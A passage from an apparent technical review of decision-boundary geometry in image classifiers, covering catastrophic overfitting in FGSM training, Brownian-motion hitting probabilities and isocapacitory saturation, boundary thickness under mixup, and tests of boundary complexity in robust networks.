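F is 1 at both the image and the FGSM example, so the network labels both correctly. But between s = 0.28 and s = 0.72, F is negative and the label is wrong. With a limit of 8 brightness levels, these errors occur between 2.2 and 5.8 levels from the image.

The slope at the image is −5, so a linear approximation predicts that F will fall to −4 by the end of the step. FGSM relies on this approximation and jumps over the error region. PGD started at the image with steps of 2 levels would be inside the region after two steps.

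Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this failure catastrophic overfitting. They found that FGSM training could work well if each step started from a random point in the cube around the image. On CIFAR-10, a network trained for six minutes reached 45% accuracy under PGD with a limit of 8 levels. But with some settings, accuracy under PGD suddenly collapsed during training. They suggested monitoring this accuracy on a few training images and stopping when it fell.

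Kim, Lee and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training*, linked catastrophic overfitting to the shape of the decision boundary. Accuracy under PGD fell to 0% within a few epochs, while accuracy under FGSM rose towards 100%. They found that the network misclassified points between the image and the end of the attack step, even though it classified the end correctly, and called this decision boundary distortion. To prevent this, they checked several points along the step and trained on the misclassified point closest to the image, instead of always using the end.

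Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, showed that random starting points don't reliably prevent the collapse, and that it can happen even in a network with a single convolutional layer. Their remedy, GradAlign, penalises differences in direction between the gradient at the image and the gradient at a random point in its cube. A single step approximates the worst case better when the gradient keeps its direction. GradAlign resembles the CURE penalty, but it compares only the directions of the gradients, so making them smaller doesn't by itself reduce the penalty.

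*Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) avoided the extra gradient calculation by adding stronger noise before the FGSM step and not clipping the result to the original cube. So random noise, which protects only weakly on its own, can help prevent a specific distortion when combined with an attack.

The data also affect when the collapse happens. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2023), Ortiz-Jiménez, de Jorge and colleagues added to each training image an artificial pattern that helped identify its class. This caused catastrophic overfitting at much smaller values of ε than usual. They argue that the easy pattern encourages the network to take a shortcut that works against single-step attacks but not against stronger ones.

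Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, observed that catastrophic overfitting is more common when the attack is limited by an ℓ∞ norm than by an ℓ2 norm, and linked it to gradients concentrated in a few pixels. In these cases an ℓ∞ step, which changes every pixel by the same amount, points in a very different direction from the gradient. Their method adjusts the norm during training according to how concentrated the gradient is, without adding noise or a penalty.

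## Measuring fine-scale shape with Brownian motion

FGSM training can leave a narrow error region between the image and the point the attack reaches. Random noise can miss such a region too, because each noisy copy tests only one point. A continuous random path from the image detects any error region it passes through, even if it ends outside that region. In 2021, Georgiev and colleagues used such paths to look for detail in the decision boundary that distances and error volumes don't capture.

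### Random paths and heat

Brownian motion is the standard mathematical model of a particle that moves at random. For an image with n values, each value follows its own independent, continuous random path. Over any time interval of length h, the value changes by a Gaussian amount with mean 0 and variance h, regardless of its earlier changes. After time t, the resulting image has the same distribution as the original plus Gaussian noise with σ = √t, and it typically lies √(nt) from the original.

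The hitting probability is the chance that a path ω from the image x enters the error set E at any moment up to time t:

$$\psi(x,t) = \Pr\big[\,\omega(s)\in E \ \text{ for some } s \text{ between } 0 \text{ and } t\,\big]$$

Georgiev and colleagues drew a ball of radius r around each image and chose the running time t so that r = √(nt). A path then typically reaches the surface of the ball right at the end of its running time. For a CIFAR-10 image and t = 0.01, which corresponds to noise with σ = 0.1, r is 5.54.

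They arrived at ψ by thinking about heat. Suppose all of space starts at temperature 0, and from then on we hold the decision boundary at temperature 1. The temperature u at a correctly classified image rises as heat reaches it, following the heat equation

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} = \tfrac12\,\Delta u$$

where Δ adds up the second derivatives in all n directions. The temperature at x after time t equals ψ(x, t). To see why, let the particle make one tiny move. Its chance of hitting the boundary is the average, over all such moves, of its chance from the new position in the time that remains. Temperature obeys the same averaging rule. Both quantities are also 1 on the boundary and start at 0 everywhere else, so they agree at all later times. This is a case of the Feynman–Kac theorem.

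Solving the heat equation on a grid is infeasible in 3,072 dimensions, but simulating Brownian paths is easy. Georgiev and colleagues ran 10,000 paths from each image, each with 400 small Gaussian steps, and checked the network's label after every step. This takes up to four million classifications per image. In *Robust or vulnerable*, a Lamarr Institute article, two of the researchers compare the boundary to an old-fashioned radiator, whose ridges and corners give off more heat than a smooth body would.

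Hitting probability can also serve as a soft kind of margin. Georgiev and colleagues proved a bound on the error rate of a compressed network, a smaller network whose hitting probabilities differ from the original's by less than η at every training image. The compressed network's error on new data is at most the original network's average hitting probability over the training images, plus η, plus a term that grows with the number of parameters and shrinks with the number of images. The bound covers only the compressed network, and they did not evaluate it for a trained network.

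### The hitting probability of a flat boundary

If the error set is a half-space at distance d, only the movement towards the hyperplane matters, and that is a Brownian motion in one dimension. At the moment the path first touches the hyperplane, it is equally likely to finish on either side. So for every path that ends beyond the hyperplane, another touches it and comes back:

$$\psi = 2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sqrt t}\right)$$

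Mathematicians call this argument the reflection principle. At a distance of 2√t, ψ is 0.0455. A single noisy copy with σ = √t lands beyond the hyperplane with half that probability, 0.0228.

Two boundaries at the same minimum distance from an image can have very different hitting probabilities. Georgiev and colleagues compare a hyperplane at distance d with a cylinder of radius d centered on the image. If d is 2√t, a path has a 4.6% chance of crossing the hyperplane. On CIFAR-10, a path is practically certain to hit the cylinder, because it moves about 55√t in all and nearly all of that movement is away from the cylinder's axis.

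### Isocapacitory saturation

A high hitting probability ψ may simply mean that the error set is large, so we have to compare ψ with the error volume μ of the ball to learn about the set's shape. The comparison uses capacity. If we hold a body at temperature 1 and keep everything far away at 0, the body's capacity is proportional to the rate at which it gives off heat once the flow is steady. The chance that a Brownian path hits a small, distant body is roughly proportional to the body's capacity.

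For a ball of radius ε in n dimensions, volume scales as εⁿ but capacity scales as ε^(n−2). In three dimensions, halving the radius cuts the volume to an eighth and the hitting probability only to a half. Raising the hitting probability to the power n/(n − 2), which is 3 in this case, makes the two scale alike. Among all bodies of the same volume, the ball has the smallest capacity, and from this Georgiev and colleagues derived an isocapacitory inequality for three or more dimensions:

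$$\mu \;\le\; c_n\,\psi^{\,n/(n-2)}$$

The constant c_n depends only on n when r = √(nt). Their formula makes it almost exactly 1 for CIFAR-10. However, their proof uses a heat equation without the factor ½, in which particles spread with variance 2t, while their simulated paths spread with variance t. For the simulated paths the same proof gives a constant of about 2. This doesn't affect the measurements, which use the ratio without the constant:

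$$\tau = \frac{\psi^{\,n/(n-2)}}{\mu}$$

This ratio is the isocapacitory saturation, τ. Despite its name, it increases as the error set moves away from the extreme case. Flattening a lump into a thin sheet of the same volume makes it easier for Brownian motion to hit, so τ rises. Surface area alone doesn't determine how easy a set is to hit. Georgiev and colleagues give the example of a book opened at 180, 90 or 45 degrees, which becomes harder to hit as it closes even though its surface area stays the same.

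On CIFAR-10 the exponent is 1.0007, which changes a hitting probability of 0.02 by about 0.3%, so τ is very nearly ψ/μ. In high dimension, μ is also close to the share of paths that end in the error set, unless the error set lies very close to the surface of the ball. Of the paths that hit the error set, about one in τ therefore ends inside it.

### Half-spaces, sheets and gentle bends

For a half-space, half of the paths that hit also finish inside, so τ is 2. At a distance of 2√t, for example, ψ/μ is 0.0455/0.0228. The exact formula by Georgiev and colleagues replaces the Gaussian probability in the denominator with the volume of the cap that the hyperplane cuts from the ball. Their plots show τ staying near 2 up to a threshold distance and then rising sharply, because the cap's volume eventually falls faster than the Gaussian probability. On CIFAR-10 this happens at around 10√t, where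 μ is far too small to measure.

A flat sheet 0.1√t thick, at the same distance as the half-space, has the same ψ of 0.0455, because a path still has to touch the near side to enter it. The volume drops to Φ(−2) − Φ(−2.1), or about 0.0049, so τ rises to about 9. About one in nine of the paths that hit the sheet end inside it, and the rest pass through or turn back.

The reflection argument also bounds τ when either region is convex. If the error set is convex, we can draw a plane through the point where a path first touches it, with the whole error set on the far side. The path ends beyond that plane half the time, so at most half of the hitting paths end in the error set, and τ is at least about 2. If the correct class's region is convex instead, we can draw the plane so that everything beyond it belongs to the error set. At least half of the hitting paths then end in the error set, and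 τ is at most about 2. Error sets shaped like balls, sheets or needles therefore raise τ above 2, while a boundary that wraps around the image lowers it below 2.

The effect is strong even when the bend is very slight. By time s, a path has moved about √(ns) sideways. A boundary with curvature κ in every tangent direction has by then come closer to the path's starting plane by about ½κns if it curves around the image, or retreated by as much if it bulges towards it. From the particle's position, the boundary approaches or recedes at a constant speed m = ½κn, and the hitting probability has a known formula:

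$$\psi \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{mt-d}{\sqrt t}\right) + e^{2md}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{mt+d}{\sqrt t}\right)$$

The first term is approximately μ. If we choose d to make it 1%, the formula gives these values of τ for a CIFAR-10 image:

| Radius of curvature | Boundary curves around the image | Boundary bulges towards the image |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50r | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 25r | 1.6 | 4.1 |
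| 17r | 1.5 | 9.5 |
| 12.3r | 1.4 | 72 |

Georgiev and colleagues made a similar calculation by bending a flat boundary into part of a large sphere, starting from a radius of 15r. Isoperimetric saturation, the measure of flatness based on median distances, stayed at 96% or more throughout, while τ changed greatly. The best argument for their method is that it responds to bends far too slight for the older measure to detect.

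### Cones, wedges and spikes

A cone-shaped error set holds a measurable share of the noisy copies only if the cone is almost flat. Suppose the error set is a round cone with its tip towards the image and its sides tilted back by 5 degrees from flat. By the end of a CIFAR-10 path, which has gone 55√t sideways, the cone's surface is 4.8√t farther back than its tip. Even if the tip touched the image, the cone would hold less than a millionth of the noisy copies. Georgiev and colleagues therefore plotted τ only for almost flat cones, and found that these behave like half-spaces. Very wide wedges, the regions between two intersecting hyperplanes, also behave like half-spaces. A wedge narrows in only one direction, so it keeps a measurable volume at much sharper angles than a cone does.

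For spikes, they proved that τ grows without limit as a cylinder pointing at the image gets thinner. If its radius shrinks by a factor λ, its capacity scales as λ^(n−3) and its volume as λ^(n−1), and putting these into the definition of τ gives

$$\tau \sim \lambda^{-2/(n-2)}$$

In three dimensions this is λ⁻², so a cylinder ten times thinner has a τ a hundred times larger. For CIFAR-10 the exponent is −0.00065, so making the cylinder a million times thinner would raise τ by less than 1%, while the probability of hitting the cylinder would fall to almost zero. The theorem is correct, but it doesn't imply that τ can detect needles in a real network.

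Georgiev and colleagues also tested the measure in two dimensions, where they could see the boundary. They generated 1,250 points in a plane, with two classes alternating around a circle, and trained small networks on them. The exponent n/(n − 2) is undefined in two dimensions, and their value of about 3.32 for a flat boundary at μ = 10% matches the ratio ψ/μ without an exponent. In this test, τ did pick out pockets. With 20 units per layer, its values formed two groups, around 3 and 4.3. The lower group came from points between long, nearly flat-sided strips, and the higher one from points near small, curved pockets. With 100 units per layer, most values were near 4.3.

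### Results on CIFAR-10 and MNIST

Georgiev and colleagues measured τ and isoperimetric saturation on the same networks. They trained the two main networks, a Wide-ResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and LeNet-5 for MNIST, in four ways: on unaltered images, with added FGSM examples, with PGD examples, and on images with Gaussian noise of variance 0.4. The Wide-ResNet's accuracy on unaltered test images was 94.6% after standard training, 87.1% with FGSM, 85.1% with PGD and 86.1% with noise.

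The balls were also the same, with μ = 1% for each of 1,000 test images, so a flat boundary gives ψ = 2% and τ = 2 at any distance. Because μ is fixed, ψ and τ rise and fall together.

Isoperimetric saturation moved towards its flat value in the two main networks, but τ did not settle at its flat value after any kind of training. Noise training consistently lowered τ somewhat, while FGSM and PGD training had little effect. In the three smaller CIFAR-10 networks, both noise training and adversarial training lowered τ, and the network with standard training looked flatter by this measure than the other two. In the second MNIST network, τ was not sharply concentrated around the flat value either. The results are box plots without printed medians, so the size of these differences is hard to state.

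Georgiev and colleagues report that τ stayed well below the value for a flat boundary overall. They suggest that a simple shape, an almost flat boundary that curves around the image with a radius of 12.3r, would give values similar to those found after adversarial or noise training on CIFAR-10. The formula above gives τ = 1.4 for such a boundary, so about 70% of the paths that hit the error set would also finish in it.

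This is hard to reconcile with their summary that "wiggly and fuzzy" regions persist at a fine scale. The Lamarr Institute article goes further and concludes that robust networks have surfaces that are locally sharp and jagged. Spikes and small pockets would raise τ above 2, but the typical value was below 2. A boundary could have both a broad bend that lowers τ and small pockets that partly offset the decrease. But a single number per image can't separate the two effects, and the broad bend alone is enough to explain the typical result.

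The evidence for spikes comes from the few images with τ above 10, which made up as much as 1.3% of images after standard training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after noise training. Georgiev and colleagues took this to mean that high-dimensional boundaries have few spiky regions, but that defensive training may add some. They suggested that such training imposes extra geometric conditions, which sometimes conflict and force the boundary into awkward shapes.

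Out of 1,000 images, those shares come to about 13, 21 and 26. Counts this small vary by four or five from sample to sample, so the rise after adversarial training could be chance, and the rise after noise training is only modest evidence of a real effect. If the sample included misclassified test images, they may also contribute to the rises. Every path from such an image starts inside the error set, so ψ is 1 and τ is 100 when μ is 1%. The defensively trained networks misclassified more than twice as many test images as the standard one.

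Georgiev and colleagues also tried to control τ through training. They followed Brownian paths from MNIST images until the paths hit the boundary, added the images at those points to the training set, and retrained LeNet-5. Isoperimetric saturation stayed about the same, but τ rose significantly, and the network did worse than all the others under PGD, Gaussian noise and simulated fog. Training on these points apparently did not move the boundary away evenly.

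### What an unchanged hitting probability means

Georgiev and colleagues concluded that adversarial training does not make a network much less susceptible to random continuous paths, but this holds only when the paths are rescaled with the ball. The ball grew after defensive training, so the later measurement used longer paths. If a flat boundary moves ten times further from an image, the ball with μ = 1% also becomes ten times larger and ψ stays at 2%, even though paths of the original length would now almost never hit the boundary. Since the balls grew and ψ did not rise, paths of a fixed length must on average have hit less often than before.

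The rescaling helps in studying shape because τ, unlike principal curvatures, doesn't change when everything is enlarged by the same factor.

They also show a CIFAR-10 image altered by PGD next to one altered by a random path that has just hit the boundary. The randomly altered image is far noisier, and they present this as a sign of how far spikes reach beyond the boundary's average distance. A flat boundary would produce the same contrast, since at μ = 1% a flat boundary is about 24 times closer to the image than a typical noisy copy is.

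### Whether τ can identify spikes

A high τ means that paths often enter the error set and leave again, but it doesn't identify the cause. The sheet in the earlier example has a τ of about 9, and so does a gentle bulge with a radius of 17r. Even the outliers above 10 could therefore come from broad bulges instead of thin regions.

Georgiev and colleagues proved that, at a fixed distance, larger values of τ imply greater curvature. Their pointwise bound on the largest curvature, which applies once that curvature is high enough, contains the factor τ^(1/n). On CIFAR-10, raising τ from 2 to 1,000 increases this factor by 0.2%, so in practice the bound barely depends on τ. Their theorem that a flat boundary gives the lowest τ also assumes that the boundary lies entirely beyond the plane touching it at the point nearest the image. This excludes boundaries that curve around the image, which is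 the shape the typical measurements suggest.

The simulation underestimates τ because a path can cross the boundary and return between two checks. Each of the 400 steps moves a path by about 0.05√t along any fixed direction. For a flat boundary, a standard correction treats the missed crossings as moving the boundary away by 0.58 of a step, which would lower the measured τ from 2 to about 1.85. One passage in the appendix mentions about 10,000 steps, which would give 1.97. The line that marks the flat value in the plots is therefore slightly too high for the simulated paths, but this explains only a small part of a drop to 1.4.

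Coarse steps cause more error when regions are thin. If a sheet at distance 2√t is only 0.01√t thick, a path that reaches it has on average 1.5 of its 400 checked points inside, and many such paths have none. A simulation would miss these paths, even though a true Brownian path can't jump over the sheet. Repeating the measurement with smaller steps would be a useful test, because ψ would soon settle for a smooth bulge but would keep rising for very thin sheets until the steps were smaller than the sheets.

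Sampling error is large for single images but small for averages over many images. With 10,000 paths, an estimate of ψ = 2% has a standard error of 0.14 percentage points. An estimate of μ = 1% from 10,000 points has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Together, these errors make τ uncertain by about 12%, so even a perfectly flat boundary would give values scattered between roughly 1.75 and 2.25. This explains some of the spread in the box plots, but it can't explain a median well below 2 over 1,000 images, or values above 10.

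A more fundamental limitation is that μ must be 1%. At μ = 0.01%, 10,000 random points would contain about one error, and τ would be useless. Georgiev and colleagues therefore had to use balls large enough to contain plenty of error volume, where broad regions of error dominate both ψ and μ. A needle of error that only one path in 10,000 hits would change τ by 0.01. The measurement would look almost the same with or without the needle, even if it were extremely close to the image and an attack could find it at once.

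### Random paths and straight rays

Paiton and colleagues concluded that their distances contradict the idea that sharp protrusions of the boundary cause adversarial examples. Their measurements don't conflict with those behind the jagged surfaces described in the Lamarr Institute article, although the two claims sound incompatible.

Paiton and colleagues used rays within subspaces of up to 50 dimensions, chosen because the boundary is close along their axes, and the binary search along each ray could skip a thin crossing. Brownian paths spread over all 3,072 dimensions, so only about 13% of a path's length lies in any given 50-dimensional subspace. The rays are therefore better at showing the broad outline of the boundary where attacks succeed, while the paths are better at detecting thin sheets elsewhere, if the sheets are wide enough to hit. A random ray or path would miss a needle that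 is thin in hundreds of directions.

On typical images, both sets of results suggest few sharp protrusions, one because distances grow smoothly and the other because τ is below 2. The outliers in τ don't contradict the distance results. If 1.3% of images have an unusually high τ, a sample of 100 images, as Paiton and colleagues used, would contain none of them about a quarter of the time. Even if the sample did contain one, a ray search might not recognise it.

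The results conflict on which way the boundary bends. Paiton and colleagues and Fawzi and colleagues both found that the boundary tends to bulge towards the image after standard training, which should push τ above 2. But they measured curvature at the boundary points closest to the image, while Brownian paths cross the boundary much further out. The boundary could bulge towards the image near its closest point and wrap around the image further out. The studies also used different networks, and nobody has measured both curvature and τ on the same one.

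No later study seems to have repeated the τ measurements, although Georgiev and colleagues released their code. The nearest thing to independent support is the finding by Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, that robust networks learn more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. They used the geometry of sets of nearest neighbours, not random paths, so their result doesn't confirm the values of τ or the existence of spikes.

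## Thickness and complexity of the boundary between classes

Thickness and complexity describe the boundary between classes more broadly than distance, error volume, curvature and hitting probability, which describe it around one image. Thickness is the distance over which the network's probabilities shift from one class to another, and complexity is the number of flat pieces that make up the boundary. One study found more complex boundaries in robust networks, which seems to conflict with the curvature results.

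### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models* (2020), defined thickness using pairs of inputs with different labels. Suppose the network labels x_r as class i and x_s as class j, and let g be the probability of i minus the probability of j. Thickness is the length of the part of the straight line between the two inputs on which g lies between two chosen values, α and β, averaged over many pairs:

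$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\|x_r-x_s\|_2\int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha<g(x(t))<\beta\}\,dt\right], \qquad x(t)=t\,x_r+(1-t)\,x_s$$

The integral is the share of the line where g is in the range. Yang and colleagues usually set α = 0 and β = 0.75, so the range starts at the boundary and ends where class i leads by 75 percentage points. They took x_r from the training images and used PGD to turn it into an adversarial example x_s of a randomly chosen class. They checked 128 evenly spaced points on each line and averaged over 320 lines.

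Measuring thickness along a line between two unrelated images can be misleading. Suppose g falls steadily from 1 to −1 along a line of length 12. It spends 4.5 units between 0 and 0.75 and crosses the boundary (g = 0) after 6 units. If g instead falls, rises and falls again between 1 and −1, taking 4 units each time, it still spends 4.5 units in that range but first crosses the boundary after only 2 units. Yang and colleagues preferred to measure along the line from an image to an adversarial example because an attack tends to stop at the nearest crossing.

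### Equal distance, different thickness

Two classifiers with the same boundary can differ greatly in thickness. Suppose the input is a single number s, with the boundary at s = 0 and an image at s = 1. One classifier has the score difference F = 2s and the other has F = 20s. With two classes, g reaches 0.75 when F = ln 7, or about 1.95, so the thickness is 0.97 for the first classifier and 0.097 for the second, although the two classifiers agree on the label of every input and the image is at distance 1 from the boundary in both.

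Thickness depends on both the network's confidence and the position of the boundary. For a linear classifier with weights w, it is 1.95/‖w‖₂ at the usual settings, as long as the line is long enough to cover the range. If the line crosses the boundary once, the thickness can't exceed the distance from the image to that crossing. In that case, a thick boundary is far from the image along the attack direction, but a thin one isn't necessarily close.

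As β approaches 1, the range extends back to the image and thickness becomes the distance along the attack direction. Yang and colleagues found that this change happens suddenly, somewhere between β = 0.9 and β = 1. The steep classifier above shows why, since its thickness is only 0.26 at β = 0.99 and reaches the full distance of 1 only when β is within about four billionths of 1.

Yang and colleagues also connected thickness to the tilted boundaries that Tanay and Griffin described. Among linear classifiers that give every training image a score of at least 1 on the correct side, a larger ‖w‖₂ makes the boundary thinner and allows it to tilt further from the position with the widest margin. In adversarially trained networks, they compared the gradient of g with the line between the two images in each of 6,400 pairs of training images. The two directions were more closely aligned in networks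 with thicker boundaries, as we would expect if those boundaries were less tilted.

### Mixup and noisy mixup

Mixup is a training method that blends pairs of images and their labels in the same proportion. For example, a blend of 70% cat image and 30% dog image gets the label 70% cat and 30% dog. This trains the network to change its probabilities steadily along the line between the two images.

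Yang and colleagues proved that, with two classes, a network that fits every blend of two images exactly has the thickest possible boundary in a worst-case sense. If the range of g, from −1 to 1, is divided into 20 equal bands, the bands share the line between the images, so at least one of them covers no more than a twentieth of it. With an exact fit, g changes steadily along the line and every band covers exactly a twentieth, so no other function can make its thinnest band thicker. The researchers acknowledge that the proof requires a perfect fit and that a function that zigzags between the classes can do equally well.

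In every architecture tested on CIFAR-10, mixup gave the thickest boundaries, followed by standard training with weight decay (a penalty on large weights), then standard training without it. Accuracy on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, followed the same order. Some of the difference in thickness could come from confidence alone, because weight decay tends to keep scores small.

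Noisy mixup goes further. With a probability of 0.5, it replaces one image of a pair with random pixel values and gives this noise its own class, "NONE". To separate the effect of the extra class from the effect of blending, Yang and colleagues also trained networks that had the class but never blended noise with photographs. The ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Unaltered | Corrupted | Transferred attack, 8 levels | PGD, 8 levels | PGD, 4 levels |
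|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 96.0% | 78.5% | 46.3% | 2.0% | 6.3% |
| Mixup with separate noise class | 95.3% | 82.1% | 55.5% | 4.4% | 11.3% |
| Noisy mixup | 94.4% | 83.6% | 78.0% | 11.7% | 25.7% |

The transferred attack used adversarial examples made for a different network. Noisy mixup produced thicker boundaries than ordinary mixup and did better under every kind of attack and corruption tested. But its accuracy under PGD was only 11.7%, far below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues got from adversarial training, though on a different network. Even with noisy mixup, the boundary is still close to most images in the worst direction.

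### Thickness and the robust generalisation gap

Yang and colleagues compared the boundary thickness of adversarially and normally trained networks only on heavily saturated images, and the adversarially trained networks had thicker boundaries. Most of their evidence comes from comparing adversarially trained networks with each other.

A network can resist attacks on its training images but fail on attacked test images. The robust generalisation gap is its accuracy on attacked training images minus its accuracy on attacked test images. To explain this gap, one study trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 in 16 settings that varied the learning rate, two penalties on the weights, the length of training, or the size of a patch blanked out of each training image. Networks with thicker boundaries had smaller gaps and higher accuracy on attacked test images.

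The average distance to the boundary along the attack direction did not distinguish the more robust networks from the less robust ones. Overfitting could explain this, since training can move the boundary away from the training images without moving it away from test images. The smallest distance in the data set did not distinguish them either, because it was almost zero for every network.

A much larger study found that thickness predicts the gap only under some conditions. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (2023), Kim, Park and colleagues trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 networks, varying the architecture, the training method and six other choices. The rank correlation between thickness and the gap was almost zero (−0.02) across all the networks, but strong among those with ordinary adversarial training. Including normally trained networks probably hides the relationship, because they fail on both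 training and test images under attack and so have almost no gap, even if their boundaries are thin.

The best predictors in the full set were the loss on attacked training images (−0.78) and the correct class's lead in probability on those images (0.79), with a larger lead going with a larger gap. This lead is a margin in probability, not a distance in input space, so the result doesn't directly test Yang and colleagues' comparison. Kim and colleagues found no measure that was reliable in every setting, which *Complexity Matters* (2024) cites as a reason to look for broader measures. The evidence for thickness's advantage over distance therefore comes mainly from one architecture and one training method.

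### A robust boundary that needs more bends

A network may be able to separate two classes with either a simple boundary near the data or a complicated one further away. Yang and colleagues illustrated this with points in a 9 × 9 chessboard of small squares, 0.6 apart, with two alternating classes. They added noise in other directions to make 100 dimensions, and the network learned a boundary that followed the chessboard. They then moved the squares of one class up and those of the other down by 0.05 in a third direction, which left a narrow gap between the classes. The network now learned a simpler boundary through this gap, very close to the points.

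The switch was abrupt as the shift varied from 0.01 to 0.08. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.2 should rule out the simpler boundary, because perturbations within this limit could move points across it. The network would then have to follow every turn of the chessboard.

Yang and colleagues also repeated the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues in which a new network is trained on adversarial images with the wrong labels. The new network did worse on ordinary test images when the adversarial images came from a network with a thicker boundary. Yang and colleagues suggested that thick boundaries may be more complex, which would make the changes to the images more random, but they didn't measure complexity.

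### A test for unavoidable bends

Kienitz and colleagues define complexity as the number of linear pieces in the boundary. Since nobody can count these pieces for an image network, they looked for places where robust training would need an extra bend. They did this for each training image and each other class:

1. Take the n nearest images of the other class, which is 3,072 images for CIFAR-10. A single hyperplane can separate the original image from all of them, barring special alignments.
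2. Find the blend (weighted average) of these neighbours that is closest to the original image, and call its distance r′.
3. Compare r′ with half the distance to the nearest neighbour.

If all the neighbours are on one side of a hyperplane, every blend of them is too. A network that keeps the original image's label all the way to the closest blend therefore needs more than one hyperplane.

For example, suppose a dog is at (0, 0.5) and cats are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The blend of the cats closest to the dog is (0, 0), only 0.5 away, while each cat is 2.06 away. Discs of radius 1 around the three points don't overlap, so a classifier can be robust to changes of that size, but its boundary must dip between the cats. A straight boundary can protect all three points only against changes of up to 0.25.

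R* is the smallest r′ in the data set. On CIFAR-10, R* is 0.578 in ℓ2, while half the shortest distance between two images of different classes is 1.375. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, R* is larger than half the shortest such distance, so the test gives no evidence that robust training needs extra bends. For SVHN, Kienitz and colleagues report 0.255 in one table and 0.525 in another.

R* also depends on the size of the neighbour set. On CIFAR-10, it rises to 2.313 when each image has only two neighbours. Kienitz and colleagues chose n neighbours because larger sets may not be separable by a hyperplane, and smaller sets miss some of the closest blends.

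They then tested 13 published robust networks on the closest blends and compared them with networks of the same architectures that they had retrained normally. On CIFAR-10, 132 blends were less than 1.375 from the original image. Averaged over the 13 pairs, the robust networks gave 83% of these blends the original image's label, compared with 54% for the normally trained networks. On a larger set of 26,608 blends, chosen using each image's own nearest neighbour, the averages were 55% and 33%. The robust network had the higher share in every pair on both sets. The appendix text reverses the result for the larger set, but the table there is clear.

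Kienitz and colleagues concluded that robust networks learn more complex boundaries. When a network gives the neighbours their correct labels but gives the blend the original image's label, its boundary must bend. The test detects only this kind of bend, so a normally trained network could still have many small ripples elsewhere and more linear pieces in total. The result is good evidence that robust networks make more of these bends, but weaker evidence that their boundaries are more complex overall.

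### R* as a limit on perturbation size

Kienitz and colleagues also proposed R* as the largest useful ℓ2 perturbation for training. Most of the 132 blends are blurred and show no recognisable object, so training a network to give them the original label amounts to training it on wrong labels.

An ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 8 brightness levels exceeds R* if it changes about 340 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values by the full amount. With a limit of 4 levels, it must change about 1,360 values. This smaller attack can also exceed R*, since changing all 3,072 values gives an ℓ2 distance of 0.87. Kienitz and colleagues concluded that it stays within R* because they counted the image's 1,024 pixels, not the three colour values in each pixel.

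The experiments don't show a sharp limit at R*. Adding the 132 blends to the CIFAR-10 training set, with their original labels, made no measurable difference to test accuracy. Adding the larger set lowered accuracy on unaltered test images but raised it under Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0%. Giving the blends in the larger set the neighbours' label instead improved accuracy on unaltered images, which suggests that the original labels were harmful.

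However, adversarial training doesn't usually use these exact blends, and R* comes from the worst case among 450,000 pairs of an image and another class. Mądry and colleagues trained with a limit of 8 levels, which can be three times R*, and their models still became much more robust. R* is better understood as the distance at which label conflicts may begin than as an upper limit on useful perturbations.

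### Flat near images and bent between them

More bends overall can coexist with less curvature near the images. Suppose cats and dogs lie in columns 4 units apart. In the first column, and every second one after it, the cat is at height 0.1 and the dog at −1.9. In the other columns, the cat is at 1.9 and the dog at −0.1. Two boundaries can separate all the cats from all the dogs:

| | Simple boundary | Robust boundary |
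|---|---|---|
| Height in the first column and every second one after it | 0.05 | −0.9 |
| Height in the other columns | −0.05 | 0.9 |
| Shape | Straight lines from column to column | Level for 1 unit either side of each column, with straight slopes between |
| Distance to the closer image in each column | 0.05 | 1 |
| Bends per column | 1 | 2 |

The simple boundary bends at the point nearest the closer image in each column. The robust boundary lies at distance 1 from every image and is flat around the nearest boundary points, but it has twice as many bends. It would therefore look flatter than the simple boundary if judged by curvature at the nearest points, but more complex if judged by the number of pieces.

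The same thing may happen in image networks. The weaker flattening that Paiton and colleagues found between pairs of test images doesn't rule out extra bends there, because a line between two images can miss them. In the example, the line from the first column's cat to the next column's dog crosses the robust boundary halfway up a straight slope and misses both bends.

Results on linear regions provide less direct evidence. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) describes earlier experiments in which trained ReLU networks became flat near data points, while the creases between linear regions gathered around the decision boundary. Robustness rose as the number of regions near the data fell. The boundary could therefore have many pieces, but counting them isn't enough to measure how much it bends, because a crease can be so slight that it hardly bends the surface.

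A more direct test would follow the boundary from the point nearest one image to the point nearest another and add up how much its perpendicular direction turns along the way. Between neighbouring columns, this total is about 3 degrees for the simple boundary and 84 degrees for the robust one. The test should compare networks with the same architecture and data but different training, using several training runs of each. It would confirm the explanation only if the boundaries of adversarially trained networks turned less near the images and more between them, with lengths measured relative to the distance from image to boundary. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this test.
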